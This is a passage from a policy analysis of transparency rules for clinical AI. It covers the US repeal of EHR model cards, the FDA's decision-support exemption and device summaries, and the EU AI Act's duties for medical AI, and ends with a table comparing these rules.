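The EHR Association, the trade group for the developers who had to produce the cards, claimed in an April 2025 letter that clinicians had no time for them. The cards were then less than four months old. The EHR Association (2026) has since said it is pleased that the final rule adopts a number of its recommendations.

The office added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened a card. This is weak evidence that nobody had, because public evidence would exist only if someone had counted the views and published the figures. For another function, the same proposal cites developers' own counts, including 66 million medications that Epic's customers reconciled in 2024. The office could have asked developers to count card views too.

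The office is probably still right about clinicians. A nurse who sees a sepsis alert needs to know about one patient, and a list of training data seldom helps with that.

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed the repeal, and some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy, approve and oversee software. If so, counting views at the bedside would understate the cards' influence. For example, if five committee members read a card once before the hospital starts using a tool on 100,000 patients a year, the card may have influenced which tool was used for all those patients, even though almost no clinician opened it.

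California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, found some evidence that hospitals need this information. His office began asking hospitals about their algorithms in August 2022. Many said that they relied on vendors' assurances that a tool was unbiased, and that vendors kept important details secret. Some had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether that reduced bias. The inquiry began more than two years before the cards appeared, so its findings are better evidence that hospitals needed information than that the cards met that need.

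Bonta also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. He also notes that the coalition has introduced its model cards in 36 health systems. The survey is weaker evidence of demand, because the coalition promotes its own cards and respondents can easily call transparency important. The cards' use in health systems is better evidence, but it also suggests that some hospitals can get the information without a federal rule.

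Neither side showed whether the cards changed what hospitals bought or how patients fared. Discouragingly, many organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model eight months after the cards became compulsory, despite its poor results in the test at Michigan. Replacing a model takes work, and some organisations may have had good results with it locally, but evidently not every hospital acts on information about a model's faults.

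### What replaces the cards

Hospitals can still use their contracts to demand the 31 facts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so at purchase and at every update. Large hospital groups may succeed, but small ones have less bargaining power. The government accepted that argument elsewhere in the same rule. It had planned to drop all 13 privacy and security requirements but kept them after providers objected. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) reports that small and rural providers were the most worried, because they would struggle to get such features written into a contract.

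Gayed, who writes for investors, approves of the rule because, in his view, it kept federal requirements for security, which buyers cannot easily check, and left vendors' explanations of their AI to the market, the FDA and anti-discrimination law. But buyers can't easily check a model's training data either, as the Californian hospitals found.

The anti-discrimination rule is a poor substitute for the cards because hospitals need much the same information the cards provide in order to comply with it. The rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar factors as inputs. Bonta argues that this becomes much harder if developers don't have to disclose their tools' inputs.

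A list of inputs would not reveal every unfair model. Bonta's letter describes a widely used program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the program underestimated their needs. It could do this without using race as an input. A careful buyer would have had a reason to ask questions if the card had shown that the program predicted costs rather than illness.

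Makers also write the cards for their own tools. Bonta mentions a 2024 settlement between Texas and a healthcare AI developer accused of making false claims about its products. He uses the case to argue for better cards, but it is equally a reason for hospitals to test a tool on their own patients, whatever is on its card.

The government had a reasonable case for removing the cards from clinicians' screens, but a much weaker one for ending the duty to supply the facts at all, since a developer could send buyers a document at purchase and after each update for far less than it costs to build and maintain a display. Buyers want help evaluating AI tools, and the healthcare sector asked the same department for it in June 2026, according to Olsen (2026) in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*.

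### Decision support outside device law

The FDA cannot fill the whole gap, because many tools in health records are not medical devices in law. The Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. A tool escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

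1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives its recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

For the fourth condition, the FDA wants makers to state the tool's purpose, its intended users and patients, and its inputs. Makers should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how they validated it. For each patient, the tool should point out relevant gaps, such as a missing test result.

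Much of this was on the model cards too, so makers who want to stay outside device law still have a reason to disclose it. Enforcement differs, because an outside body certified health-record software, but a maker decides for itself that its tool is exempt from device law, without having to ask the FDA first.

Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alert, normally counts as a device however good its explanations are, because a clinician who has to act within minutes has no time to review the basis for the advice. A tool that suggests a change in long-term blood pressure treatment is less likely to count as a device, because the doctor can look up the evidence before the next appointment.

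The FDA also worries about automation bias, particularly when software gives a single answer. In its 2022 guidance, the agency favoured tools that offer a list of options. But under the 2026 version, it does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the tool meets the other conditions.

A list may not protect clinicians from accepting wrong advice. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists accepted GPT-4's wrong first choice much more often when they saw a list of five diagnoses than when they saw only one. The fourth condition, that clinicians can review the basis for advice, has a similar weakness, because experiments suggest that they often miss errors even when they are given an explanation.

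### Whether a language model can qualify

Whether a language model qualifies depends on what "basis" means. If it means the process that produced the advice, no current model clearly qualifies, because its stated reasons may not be what led to the answer. If it means the evidence for the advice, some models could qualify. For example, if a model recommends an antibiotic, quotes a guideline that supports the choice and lists the patient's kidney results and allergies, a doctor can check all of that without knowing how the model works. The doctor can check almost nothing if a model suggests a rare disease and says only that the symptoms "fit the overall pattern".

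The second reading is more sensible, because the condition exists to let clinicians judge the advice for themselves. But it leaves a serious gap, because most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in language models' advice were omissions. A doctor can confirm that a cited guideline supports the antibiotic and still not notice that the model failed to recommend an urgent scan.

Language models also tend to answer any question from any user. A general chatbot advises patients as well as doctors, and discusses crushing chest pain as well as mild rashes, so it would have difficulty meeting the third and fourth conditions. Its maker would have to limit the product to professionals and to questions that leave time for review. The maker would also have to prevent the model from interpreting scans, which many models can now do.

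### What the FDA's public summaries leave out

When the FDA clears a device, it publishes a summary of the evidence, but these summaries often lack important details. The 2025 review of 691 AI devices cleared through 2023, cited earlier, found that 46.7% of summaries omitted the study design, 53.3% omitted the size of the training sample, and 95.5% omitted demographic information about patients. Another 2025 audit, in *npj Digital Medicine*, scored 1,012 devices on transparency and found an average of 3.3 out of 17. More than half of the summaries reported no measure of performance.

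These audits covered only what the public can see. Makers may have given the FDA more information in confidence, so a missing figure does not prove that nobody measured it. But a hospital choosing between two devices cannot use figures that only the FDA has seen.

The summary for the Bayesian Health sepsis device shows that fuller disclosure is possible. It lists the inputs, gives the number of false flags and reports that the device missed its sensitivity goal. The maker published this without losing its clearance, so other makers could probably at least state how many patients they tested and describe those patients.

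Under the model-card rule, a risk score that the FDA had never reviewed could therefore come with more information than a device it had cleared. The government has removed that rule, which was more demanding than the one for devices, instead of requiring fuller summaries from device makers.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs approval from an independent assessor. That includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Makers of such systems will have three main duties that bear on transparency:

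- They must give hospitals instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may fail and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients.
- The system must automatically log events while it runs.
- Its design must let the people who oversee it understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it.

Hospitals must assign trained people to oversee the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

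The act originally set August 2, 2027 as the starting date for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2, 2028 at the latest. A month later it also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act where most of these duties would apply only through later rules under device law. No maker has had to comply yet, so there is no evidence of whether the duties work.

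The oversight duty is the most doubtful of the three. The act requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness offers little protection. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even though all of them had been trained to judge a model's output.

The logs look more promising, because records of use can reveal things that no maker would put on a card. One example is WISeR, a US Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records of the pilot that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. They show that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The AI was not necessarily wrong in all 22, since a cautious system should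 pass doubtful requests to a person. But the records give the public a figure to question, particularly as the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denied requests.

### Which kind of transparency each rule demands

The four senses of transparency set out earlier were disclosure, a record of what the model did, an interpretable model, and an explanation of a particular output. The rules compare as follows:

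| Rule | Disclosure | Record | Interpretable model | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model cards, until December 28, 2026 | Yes, 31 facts for users of the software | No | No | No |
| FDA exemption for decision support | Yes, to the clinician | No | No | Yes, the basis for each recommendation |
| FDA public summaries | Yes, but often very little | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, once it applies to devices | Yes, to the hospital | Yes | No | Only in part |

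The EU entry for explanations is "only in part" because makers must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". The act also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. That right covers uses such as emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare, but not medical devices in general. This roughly matches the view of Babic and colleagues, who would not require explanations for most medical AI but want clear criteria when a model is used to ration care.

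None of the four rules requires an interpretable model, even for risk scores built from health records, where such a model might be as accurate as an opaque one, or nearly so. A maker could comply with any of them and still sell an opaque model that had learned that asthma protects people from pneumonia. The maker might disclose that the training patients had received the usual hospital care, but a buyer would have to work out how that affected the model's predictions for patients with asthma.
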